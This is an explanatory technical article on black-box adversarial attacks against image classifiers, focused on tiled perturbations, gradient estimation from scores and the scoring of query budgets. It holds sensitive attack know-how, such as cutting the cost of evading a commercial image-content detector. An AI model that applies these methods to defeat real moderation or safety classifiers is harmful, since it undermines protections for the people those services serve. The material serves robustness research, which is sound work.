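# Tiled perturbations in black-box attacks on image classifiers

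## Black-box attacks and the cost of queries

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "goose" or "park bench". Small changes to those values, often too small for a person to notice, can make the classifier return the wrong label. The array of changes is called a perturbation, and the altered picture that gets the wrong label is called an adversarial example. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute a good perturbation directly. An attacker who can only send pictures and read the answers has to search for one, and each picture sent takes time or costs money. Tiled perturbations, which apply the same change to all the pixels in a small square, are a way to shorten that search.

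### What the attacker may change and what the attacker can see

Without a limit on the perturbation the problem is trivial, since the attacker could send a different picture. Researchers therefore set a limit, ε, and usually measure the perturbation in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 0.05, about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Limits in the two norms are not directly comparable. In a picture with 268,203 values, changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of about 26, whereas Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, call 4 a typical ℓ2 limit.

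An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that targeted attacks need only modestly larger perturbations, and that the difference shrinks as images get larger.

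NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Some authors now call the latter "closed-box". *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and sorts the interfaces into those that return only the top label, those that add confidence scores for the top few labels, and those that return a score for every label. If a small change to a picture of a goose lowers the score for "goose" from 0.99 to 0.97, an attacker using a score-based attack learns that the change helped, even though the label stays the same. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell from that query whether the change helped.

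Attacks need more queries when the classifier returns less information. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a convolutional network from 2015, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. The success rate fell from 99.2% with all the scores to 90% with the top label alone.

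Providers of real services limit how fast users can send queries and charge for them, and sending many near-identical pictures may raise suspicion. In the 2018 paper's example, a commercial detector of indecent images charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries on a single picture would have cost about $2,400. Suya and colleagues point out that someone running the model in an encrypted enclave on their own machine can query it as often as they like. Still, the number of queries has become the standard measure of an attack's efficiency. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, prefer it to elapsed time because time mostly reflects the attacker's hardware.

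### The loss gradient, with and without access to it

The loss, L, is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a picture with a known label. It rises as the right label's score falls, so an untargeted attacker wants to raise it. The loss gradient, g, has one entry for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases.

A white-box attacker can read off g and use it at once. The one-step sign attack, better known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

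x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The attack uses only the sign of the loss gradient for each pixel value and changes every value by the full amount the ℓ∞ limit allows. The limit applies to each value separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the limit would raise it more.

The loss is not a straight-line function, and the signs change as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps of size η and computing a fresh gradient before each:

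xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ + η · sign(gₜ₋₁))

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which puts the picture back inside the limit. Under ℓ∞ it clips any value that has drifted more than ε from the original. Under ℓ2 it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε, and the step uses the gradient scaled to unit length in place of the signs. (The attack climbs the loss, despite the name. A targeted attack really does descend, on the loss for the chosen label.)

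A black-box attacker has no g, but the scores are enough to estimate it. The attacker picks a direction v, moves the picture a small distance δ along it, and compares the losses:

(L(x + δv) − L(x)) / δ ≈ g · v

This is the finite difference method. A smaller δ improves the approximation until rounding and noise outweigh the difference. If v changes a single pixel value, the result is a single entry of g, so repeating the measurement for each value recovers the whole gradient. This requires one query for each of the D pixel values, plus one for the unchanged picture. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels in three colour channels, so D = 268,203 and computing the gradient at one point needs 268,204 queries. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would need nearly 2.7 million.

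An attack can succeed even with an inaccurate gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tried the one-step sign attack on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest at random, and the classifier still mislabelled more than 60% of the pictures. About half of the randomly chosen signs were correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

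### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, produce such a poor gradient cheaply. The method as Ilyas and colleagues adapted it for attacks in 2018 goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u, a full-size array of independent Gaussian values, one for each pixel value.
2. Query the classifier twice, at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is a small step.
3. Subtract the second score from the first and multiply u by the difference. A direction that raises the score gets a positive weight, and one that lowers it counts in reverse.
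4. Repeat for q directions, add up the weighted directions and divide by 2qσ.

The NES estimate replaces g in projected gradient descent. For small σ, each weight is close to 2σ times g · u, so NES approximately takes finite differences along random directions instead of along single pixels. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) shows that the average converges to the gradient of the score smoothed by Gaussian noise of width σ, which nearly equals g when σ is small.

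How good is the estimate? The usual yardstick is its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A short argument gives the answer. Take D perpendicular directions. The squared length of g is the sum of its squared components along them, and if the directions are random, none has any claim to a larger share than another. Each captures 1/D of the squared length on average, and q of them capture q/D. The estimate is the part of g that lies along those q directions, and its cosine similarity to g is the square root of the share captured:

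expected cosine similarity ≈ √(q/D)

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that the squared version of the rule holds exactly for perpendicular directions. The Gaussian directions of NES are nearly perpendicular in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so the rule approximately holds for them too, as long as q is far below D.

For q = 100 directions on Inception v3, where D = 268,203, the formula gives a similarity of √(100/268,203), or about 0.02. The estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, and making it takes 200 queries if they are paired. Because similarity grows with the square root of q, four times as many directions only double it, and reaching 0.5 would take D/4, or about 67,000 directions.

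When attackers see only labels, the same rule holds with a slightly worse constant. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies an attack that starts on the border between two labels and records only which side each random step lands on. It finds that the expected similarity is again proportional to √(q/D), and also about 0.02 for 100 queries on 224 × 224 pixel images. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact expression for a related attack, which is about 0.8 × √(q/D) for large D. Keeping only the sign of each measurement therefore reduces the similarity by about a fifth. The much larger gap in total queries between score-based and label-only attacks must have other causes, for example the queries needed to find the border.

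An estimate with a similarity of 0.02 is useful because the attack takes many steps. The errors in successive estimates are independent and largely cancel, while the small correct part adds up. The attacker can take a few steps with accurate estimates or many with rough ones, but the total number of queries grows with D either way. In the bound that Cheng and colleagues give for smooth convex functions, the number of steps grows as D/q and each step takes about q queries, so the total does not depend on q. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the bound is only a guide for attacks.

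An attacker who searches in random directions needs more queries for larger pictures, which is odd because their adversarial examples lie closer to the original. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared versions of the same pictures at several resolutions and found that the perturbation needed for a given success rate shrinks as the resolution goes up.

Averaging the measurements more cleverly would save few queries. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES comes close to least squares, the classical method for fitting unknowns to too few measurements, and that least squares is in a natural sense optimal when nothing is assumed about the gradient. To save queries, an attacker therefore has to assume something about the gradient. One assumption is that its values at neighbouring pixels are similar, which lets a square of pixels share one unknown.

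### How researchers score attacks

A typical experiment uses a thousand or more pictures that the classifier labels correctly and allows the attack a fixed number of queries for each, often 10,000. The success rate is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example within this budget, and the failure rate is the remaining share. Papers also report the average and median number of queries. The median is less affected by a few pictures that need far more queries than the others.

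Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which can be badly misleading. Suppose attacks A and B each try ten pictures, six easy and four hard, with a budget of 10,000 queries per picture. A solves the easy ones in 500 queries each and fails on the hard ones. B solves the easy ones in 400 each and the hard ones in 6,000 each. A's average is 500 queries and B's is 2,640, even though B needs fewer queries on the easy pictures and also solves the hard ones.

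| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures solved | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average queries, solved pictures only | 500 | 2,640 |
| Average queries, all pictures, with failures counted as 10,000 | 4,300 | 2,640 |
| Average queries, the six pictures that both solve | 500 | 400 |

B is better than A on every picture, but it looks five times worse on the first average because only B's average includes the hard pictures.

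A similar case occurred when Roith and colleagues tested attacks that may change only one pixel of a picture, again on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries. Among successful attacks, a simple random search averaged 31.8 queries, while their own method, consensus-based optimization, averaged 1,131.2. But the random search succeeded on only 4.3% of the pictures, compared with 7.5% for their method. Over all the pictures, including failures, their method used fewer queries on average, 9,325.0 against 9,571.4 for the random search.

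Counting each failure as a full budget, as in that last comparison, removes the reward for failing on hard pictures, but it also makes the result depend on the budget. If the budget in the invented example is raised to 100,000, A's average over all pictures rises from 4,300 to 40,300, although A solves exactly the same pictures as before. As *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out, the median under this rule equals the budget once the success rate drops below half.

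Another remedy is to compare attacks only on the pictures that the weakest of them solved. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) recommends this as the fairer measure, and it reverses the ranking of two attacks in *Prior Convictions*. In that paper's untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3, NES failed on 22.2% of the pictures and a version of the bandit attack failed on 11.6%. Averaged over each attack's own successes, the bandit attack needed slightly more queries than NES, 1,781 against 1,735, but on the pictures that NES solved it averaged only 1,214. The drawback is that this comparison leaves out every picture the weakest attack failed on, and those are often the ones that distinguish a better attack.

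Plotting success rate against queries avoids having to choose between the two kinds of average. The curve also shows the success rate at any budget up to the maximum tested, which helps when comparing papers that use different budgets. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) plots this curve and reports the area under it alongside both averages. It stops at 2,000 queries, on the grounds that 10,000 is a huge number in reality.

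## What a tiled perturbation is

To build a tiled perturbation, an attacker divides the image into a grid of small square tiles and changes all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. The search then has one unknown for each tile and colour channel instead of one for each pixel and channel. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) calls this the "tiling trick". It credits the idea to *Prior Convictions*, where Ilyas and colleagues observed that nearby entries of the loss gradient tend to be similar.

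### From tile values to pixels

Take a picture w pixels wide and w pixels high with c colour channels, so that D = w²c, and suppose for now that the tile length k divides w. The unknowns form a small array z with w/k rows, w/k columns and c channels. A fixed map U turns z into a full-size perturbation by copying each value to all the pixels of its tile. With rows and columns numbered from zero, the pixel in row i and column j gets

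(Uz)(i, j) = z(⌊i/k⌋, ⌊j/k⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The attacker sends x + Uz to the classifier and reads the scores. Each channel has its own values in z, so one tile can become slightly redder while its neighbour becomes slightly bluer.

Programmers call this copying nearest-neighbour upsampling, and Roith and colleagues call it "pixel-tiling". In their formula, U can be any interpolation, including smooth ones that blur the edges between tiles. The perturbation is coarse, but the picture x keeps all its detail and the classifier receives an image of the usual size. Roith and colleagues then clip the sum of picture and perturbation to the valid range of pixel values, which can make a tile slightly uneven. For example, if a tile adds 0.05 to a pixel already at 0.98, that pixel can rise by only 0.02.

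The array z has (w/k)²c entries, which equals D/k². Doubling the tile length therefore cuts the number of unknowns to a quarter.

The map is linear, so adding two arrays of tile values and then copying gives the same result as copying first and adding afterwards. An attack that takes many tiled steps on the same grid therefore still produces a tiled perturbation, apart from the clipping. Some attacks tile only part of each step. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) combines queries with the gradient of a second network that the attacker owns. Its code, *attack.py*, has an option that tiles the random search directions but leaves the second network's gradient at full resolution, so the finished perturbation can vary within a tile.

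### Norms and gradients under tiling

Copying creates no new values, so the largest change in Uz is the same as the largest change in z. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can therefore clip the tile values to between −ε and ε to keep the change to every pixel within the limit.

The ℓ2 norm does change. Each value of z appears k² times in Uz, so the sum of squares grows by a factor of k² and its square root by a factor of k:

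‖Uz‖₂ = k ‖z‖₂

With 6-pixel tiles and an ℓ2 limit of 4, the array z can have length at most 4/6, or about 0.67. Cheng, Dong and colleagues divide U by k to cancel the factor of k. The columns then have length 1, and they are perpendicular because no two tiles overlap, so a random direction in the small space keeps its length in the space of pixels.

An attacker who uses NES doesn't need this correction to choose the step σ, because the same σ moves the image about equally far with or without tiles. A Gaussian array with D/k² entries has a length of about √D/k, and copying its entries into tiles increases the length to about √D, the typical length of an untiled Gaussian direction.

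To find the gradient with respect to z, consider raising a single tile value by a small amount. This raises k² pixel values by that amount, and for small changes their effects on the loss add up. The gradient entry for tile t is therefore the sum of g over the tile:

∂L(x + Uz)/∂zₜ = sum of gᵢ over all pixel values i in tile t

In matrix notation the whole gradient is Uᵀg, with g taken at the current picture x + Uz.

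Suppose the gradient entries in a 2 × 2 tile are 3, 2, 4 and −1. The attacker can measure their sum, 8, with one query in addition to the one for the unchanged picture, but can't tell from the sum that the fourth entry is negative. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker who knew all four entries would raise the first three pixels and lower the fourth, which would increase the loss by about 10ε. The tiled attacker raises all four and gains 8ε. The attacker misses much more if the entries are 3, −2, −4 and 3. Their sum is zero, so the tile looks useless, although the right untiled change would increase the loss by 12ε.

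Dividing the sum by k² gives the mean of g over the tile. Ilyas and colleagues assign this mean to every pixel in the tile to make a "tiled" gradient, which they compare with the true one. The tiled gradient is the closest tiled array to g in the ℓ2 norm, because the mean of a set of values is the number with the smallest total squared distance to them.

Summing also makes the difference between the two scores less likely to disappear in rounding and noise. If all 36 gradient entries in a 6×6-pixel tile are equal, changing the tile by δ changes the loss 36 times as much as changing one pixel by δ.

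### Counting the unknowns

Ilyas and colleagues used 6-pixel tiles in their attacks on Inception v3. Its images are 299 pixels on each side, so 50 tiles fit along a side and there are 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203. Finite differences would need 7,501 queries to measure the gradient for every tile. With 30 tiles per side, there are 2,700 unknowns.

Meunier and colleagues ran attacks with 30 and 50 tiles per side on Inception v3 and on two other convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. They also attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures. Their settings work out as follows:

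| Picture width | Tiles per side | Tile length in pixels | Unknowns | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 50 | 5 or 6 | 7,500 | 36 |
| 299 | 30 | 9 or 10 | 2,700 | 99 |
| 224 | 50 | 4 or 5 | 7,500 | 20 |
| 224 | 30 | 7 or 8 | 2,700 | 56 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 3,072 | 1 |
| 32 | 20 | 1 or 2 | 1,200 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 10 | 3 or 4 | 300 | 10 |

Most of these tile lengths are uneven because the number of tiles doesn't divide the width. A width of 299 equals 13 × 23, so 13 and 23 are the only tile lengths that fit exactly, apart from a single pixel and the whole picture. Forty-nine 6-pixel tiles cover 294 pixels, and the remaining 5 pixels become a narrower fiftieth tile. This is why the count is 7,500 rather than 268,203/36, which is about 7,450.

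In code, it is easier to fix the number of tiles and let a standard resizing function set their sizes. *attack.py* draws a 50 × 50 × 3 array for every network and enlarges it to the size of the picture by nearest-neighbour interpolation. On a 299-pixel picture, this again produces 49 tiles of 6 pixels and one of 5 along each side. On a 224-pixel picture, 24 of the 50 columns and 24 of the 50 rows are 5 pixels wide, and the rest are 4, so a tile can contain 16, 20 or 25 pixels.

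Uneven tiles cause little trouble. The ℓ∞ norm stays the same, and the gradient for a tile is still the sum over its pixels, though larger tiles have somewhat more influence. The ℓ2 norm no longer grows by a single factor k, because spreading a value over a tile of n pixels multiplies that value's ℓ2 norm by √n. *attack.py* corrects for this by rescaling each search direction after enlarging it.

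### Tile length and "number of tiles"

Papers describe the grid in two ways. Ilyas and colleagues give the tile length in pixels, so a larger number means a coarser grid. Meunier and colleagues give the "number of tiles", so a larger number means a finer grid. They count tiles because their networks take images of different sizes.

"Number of tiles" here means tiles per side, not the total. Neither 30 nor 50 could be the total in a square grid of equal squares, because neither is a square number. The CIFAR-10 experiments include a setting of "32 tiles", which makes each tile a single pixel because the images are 32 pixels wide. U then copies nothing, so the results in those rows are for untiled attacks.

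In one table, Meunier and colleagues label the number of tiles along each side "tile size". It is the same quantity as in the table headed "number of tiles", since both tables report that one of their methods averages 466 queries on Inception v3 at 30 and 510 at 50. Someone who took the label literally would picture tiles 50 pixels wide. Only six of those fit along the side of a 299-pixel picture, which would make 108 unknowns instead of 7,500. The mistake is easy to make because 6 × 50 is almost exactly 299, so both readings give a sensible-looking grid.

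### Repeated patterns

Some researchers use the word "tiling" for a different construction, the one familiar from bathroom walls. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, choose a small pattern of l × l pixels in three channels and repeat it across the whole picture. If l doesn't divide the width, they cut off the last copy at the edge. The pixel in row i and column j gets

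z(i mod l, j mod l)

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. Tiling in the sense of Meunier and colleagues looks up z by the quotient and repetition looks it up by the remainder.

Repeating a pattern also reduces the number of unknowns, to the pattern's 3l² values, but it relies on a different assumption about the gradient. The gradient for each pattern value is the sum of g over all the pixels where that value appears, which are spaced l apart across the image. This sum is large only if g is similar at those regular intervals, whereas tiles require g to be similar within a small neighbourhood.

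A single array z is enough to see the difference. Take a picture of 4 × 4 pixels with one channel, and let z be a 2 × 2 array of +1 and −1. Both constructions have four unknowns, but they turn the same z into different perturbations:

```
  z         tiled         repeated

 + -       + + - -        + - + -
 - +       + + - -        - + - +
           - - + +        + - + -
           - - + +        - + - +
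```

Tiles of 2 × 2 pixels can't produce the fine checkerboard on the right, because each tile would need both signs. A repeated 2 × 2 pattern can't produce the coarse checkerboard in the middle, because the checkerboard's top left pixel would have to match the pixel two columns to the right, which has the opposite sign.

The search fails in the same way. Suppose the loss gradient is the coarse checkerboard. Each tile sums to +4 or −4, and a tiled search finds the best perturbation quickly. In the repeated pattern, each value lands on two pixels where the gradient is +1 and two where it is −1, so all four sums are zero and no small change to the pattern has a first-order effect on the loss. If the gradient is the fine checkerboard, the tile sums are zero instead, and the repeated pattern can match the gradient exactly.

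The two constructions give the same result when a single tile covers the whole picture and the repeated pattern is one pixel, because both then add a uniform tint.

Willmott and colleagues had a reason to accept a repeating perturbation, because they were looking for a universal one that makes the classifier mislabel almost any picture. They allowed themselves only one or two queries on each picture so that a defender wouldn't notice a run of near-identical images. A universal perturbation can't depend on where the object sits in a particular picture, so a uniform texture is a more plausible choice than it would be for a single image.

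The untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks used very small patterns. The best pattern with one query per picture was 3 × 3 pixels, or 27 unknowns across three colour channels. With two queries it was 8 × 8, or 192 unknowns. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, after queries on 40,000 pictures, the 3 × 3 pattern made ResNet-50 mislabel 67% of new pictures that it had previously labelled correctly. The figure for Inception v3 was 22%, which rose to 46% with the larger pattern.

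Targeted attacks needed a much larger search space. On ResNet-50, Willmott and colleagues had to enlarge the pattern to 20 × 20 pixels for one query per picture and 32 × 32 for two. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they searched over every pixel instead of repeating a pattern.

*Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses the same construction for universal perturbations, but requires the number of copies per side to divide both the height and the width of the image. For a 299×299 image, the only options are 13 or 23 copies per side, apart from using a single copy or shrinking each copy to one pixel.

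It is even possible to draw a repeated pattern by hand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, send no queries while building their perturbation. They draw concentric circles with plotting software, shrink the drawing to 50 × 50 pixels and repeat it six times in each direction. Then they keep only the fine detail of the result, add it to a blurred copy of the picture and clip the total change to ε. With ε at 16 of the 255 brightness steps, ten ImageNet networks, among them VGG-19, Inception v3 and ResNet-152, mislabelled 89% of the pictures on average. (Here "tile-size" really does mean 50 pixels. Zhang and colleagues call the 6 × 6 arrangement the "tile-scheme", though they mix up the two terms at one point.)

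They also varied the number of copies per side from one to seven. The success rate rose quickly up to four copies and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that repetition itself helps. They suspect that blurring causes any decline beyond four copies, since they assemble the pattern at 300 × 300 pixels and then shrink it to 299. However, adding copies also shrinks the drawing and makes its lines finer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of finer lines. Their settings for harder targets suggest that fineness matters. They enlarged the drawing to 150 × 150 pixels against networks trained to resist attacks, and to 300 × 300 against another group of defended networks, where a single copy fills the picture.

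## Why neighbouring gradient values agree, and what that gains

An attacker who perturbs whole tiles learns only the sum of the gradient over each tile, so tiling helps only if the entries in a tile tend to have the same sign. Ilyas and colleagues checked this on 5,000 random ImageNet pictures, using a network whose true gradient g they could compute. For a range of tile lengths, they measured the cosine similarity between g and the tiled gradient, in which each pixel has the mean value of g over its tile.

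They describe the similarity as "relatively high" even when the tiles are large. Some similarity would remain even if neighbouring gradient values were unrelated, because the average of a tile's values still slightly resembles each of them. For tiles k pixels wide, this chance similarity is about 1/k. With 6-pixel tiles it is about 0.17, so a similarity of 0.35 would be modest in itself but twice what chance gives.

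Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared gradient values at individual pixels instead of tiles. They computed the gradient's autocorrelation, which is the correlation between its values at pixels a fixed number of rows and columns apart, for all offsets within a 9 × 9 window. They used VGG16 on 50 ImageNet pictures, in one colour channel, and a small convolutional network on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. Gradient values at nearby pixels were substantially correlated in both networks. Fifty pictures is a small sample, although each has tens of thousands of pairs of neighbouring pixels.

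### From correlation to cosine similarity

The two measurements are closely related. If Pg is the tiled gradient, averaging removes g − Pg, which sums to zero over each tile. Since Pg is constant within each tile, it is perpendicular to g − Pg. The cosine similarity between g and Pg is therefore ‖Pg‖/‖g‖.

Let m be the average squared entry of g, and let ρ be the average product of two different entries in the same tile, divided by m. If the entries average about zero over the picture, ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, averaged over all the pairs in a tile. Now take a tile whose k² entries sum to S. Squaring S gives k² squares and k²(k² − 1) products of different entries, so on average

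S² = k²m (1 + (k² − 1)ρ)

Each tile contributes S²/k² to the squared length of Pg and, on average, k²m to the squared length of g. Dividing one by the other gives

cos²(g, Pg) = (1 + (k² − 1)ρ) / k²

A small example with 2 × 2 tiles:

```
         g                 Pg

   3  1 | -1 -1       2  2 | -1 -1
   2  2 | -3  1       2  2 | -1 -1
  ------+-------     ------+-------
   0 -1 |  2  2       0  0 |  2  2
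   1  0 |  1  3       0  0 |  2  2
```

The tile sums are 8 and −4 in the top row and 0 and 8 in the bottom row. The squared length of g is 50 and that of Pg is 36, so the cosine similarity is √(36/50), or about 0.85, and ρ is 0.63. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker who knew every entry of g could raise the loss by 24ε. The tiled attacker can raise it by 20ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the tile sums. It falls short by 2ε in the bottom-left tile, where the entries cancel, and by another 2ε in the top-right tile, where it has to change the pixel with the only positive entry in the wrong direction.

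### The gain in similarity

An untiled estimate from q random directions has an expected similarity to g of about √(q/D). A tiled search has only D/k² unknowns, so the same q directions give an estimate whose similarity to Pg is √(qk²/D), which is k times higher. But Pg is only an approximation of g. Since the estimate is itself tiled, and g − Pg is perpendicular to everything tiled, its similarity to g is its similarity to Pg multiplied by cos(g, Pg). The result is

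similarity to g ≈ k · cos(g, Pg) · √(q/D) = √(1 + (k² − 1)ρ) · √(q/D)

The first square root is the gain from tiling. If ρ = 0, it equals 1, because the loss of accuracy exactly cancels the benefit of having k² times fewer unknowns. Reducing the number of unknowns therefore doesn't help by itself. If ρ is negative, tiling makes the attack worse, and at the lowest possible value, −1/(k² − 1), the gradient values in every tile sum to zero and the attacker finds nothing.

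For 6-pixel tiles the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | cos(g, Pg) | Gain in similarity | Untiled directions that one tiled direction replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

The last column is the square of the gain, because similarity grows only with the square root of the number of directions. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes each tiled direction as useful as four and a half untiled ones, although the tiled gradient then keeps only 12.5% of the squared length of g. Tiling can therefore help even when the gradient looks like noise.

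The relevant correlation, ρ, is also lower than the correlation between direct neighbours. Only 60 of the 630 pairs of pixels in a 6 × 6 tile are side by side, so ρ depends mostly on pixels two or more steps apart and generally falls as the tiles get larger.

The gain also has a ceiling, because however many queries the attacker spends, a tiled estimate can't be more similar to g than Pg is. Cheng, Dong and colleagues derive a general formula for the error of an estimate built from random directions of length 1, for small steps and any distribution of directions. If the directions are spread evenly over the tiled perturbations, their formula simplifies, and the share of the squared length of g that the estimate recovers is

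cos²(g, Pg) · q / (q + D/k² − 1)

With k = 1 this becomes q/(q + D − 1), the untiled result. For small q, the ratio of the tiled result to the untiled one is the squared gain from the table. For very large q, the tiled estimate levels off at cos²(g, Pg), while the untiled one keeps improving towards 1. On Inception v3, with 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1, the untiled search overtakes the tiled one at about 30,000 directions for a single gradient. An attacker with a typical budget of 10,000 queries for the whole attack would never reach that point.

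### Why a rough gradient is enough

For 100 directions on Inception v3, a gain of 2.1 raises the similarity from about 0.02 to about 0.04. The similarity is still low, but the increase is useful because the attack can succeed even with very inaccurate gradients. In the experiment with 20% correct signs, one step with ε = 0.05 fooled the network on more than 60% of the pictures.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If every sign were correct, the step would raise the loss, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The correct 20% supply a fifth of that increase on average. The remaining signs number more than 200,000, so right and wrong guesses among them nearly cancel. The attack is therefore about as strong as one with every sign correct and an ε of 0.01, or two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. An ordinary network often fails at perturbations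 of that size.

Ilyas and colleagues chose which signs to make correct both at random and by taking the largest gradient entries first. Getting the large entries right should matter more because they contribute more to the change in loss. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There Are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated both versions on ImageNet and added MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the signs of the largest 30% of entries correct, networks on all three datasets mislabelled about 70% of the pictures.

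The 60% in the original experiment is a share of 1,000 random pictures, some of which an ImageNet network gets wrong without any attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly excluded such pictures from their count, which removed 208 of their 1,000 on ImageNet.

Under an ℓ2 limit, they found the same attack much weaker on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This must be partly because the limits were tighter. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ allowance would give a perturbation about three times as long as the ℓ2 limit on MNIST and about five times as long on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the ℓ2 limit was also about five times tighter, but they report no such drop. Attacks may tolerate bad gradients partly because many tiny changes add up in large pictures.

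A single estimate made from few queries is still not enough. If the entries of the gradient and of the estimate roughly follow bell curves, an estimate needs a similarity of about 0.31 to get 60% of all the signs right, the same share as in the experiment with 20% set correctly. At a similarity of 0.02, it gets only 50.6% right. Reaching 0.31 with one estimate on Inception v3 would take about 25,600 perpendicular directions without tiles, or about 5,700 with 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1. Even the lower number would use up most of a normal query budget, so attackers take many steps with poor estimates instead.

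### Why compressed sensing does not help

Compressed sensing is a standard method for recovering a long list of D unknowns from a much shorter list of measurements. It works if the signal is sparse, meaning that in some known basis almost all of its length lies in a few components. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which components those are. If there are s of them, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as s · log(D/s), which is far below D when s is small. A black-box attacker could therefore estimate a sparse gradient with relatively few queries.

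Ilyas and colleagues looked for sparsity in the gradients of Inception v3 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They wrote each gradient in three bases: single pixels, wavelets (localised ripples of several sizes, which suit photographs well), and a basis built with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They added up the ℓ2 weight in the largest components of each basis and found that the weight was spread widely in all three. As they point out, the gradients could still be sparse in some other basis, but an attacker would have to find it.

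A later experiment supports the same conclusion for PCA. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed the gradients of one network, DenseNet-121, on 9,000 pictures and extracted the 9,024 main components. They then restricted an attack on a different network to searching among those components, and it did about as well as the unrestricted attack. Because the two networks' gradients may differ, the experiment also tests how well the components transfer.

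Tiling can work even if gradients aren't sparse. With 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1, the tiled perturbations make up 2.8% of the dimensions and hold 12.5% of the squared length of the gradient. Compressed sensing would fail here, since seven eighths of the signal lies outside those dimensions. But an attacker who only wants a slightly better direction can benefit, because these dimensions hold four and a half times as much of the squared length as they would if it were spread evenly, and the attacker knows in advance which ones they are.

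### Where the agreement comes from

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the gradient reflects this structure. Sahu and colleagues attribute the correlation between neighbouring gradient values to the structure of deep networks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests its explanation, for example by changing the pictures or the network and measuring the correlation again.

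Convolution makes neighbouring gradient values depend on each other, but whether they agree depends on the filters the network has learned. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the picture, and the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the signals passed back from every filter position that covers it. With a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, nine positions cover each pixel and six of those also cover the pixel next to it. Neighbours therefore receive mostly the same signals, but through different filter weights. A filter that blurs pushes both gradient values the same way, while a filter that detects edges pushes them in opposite directions.

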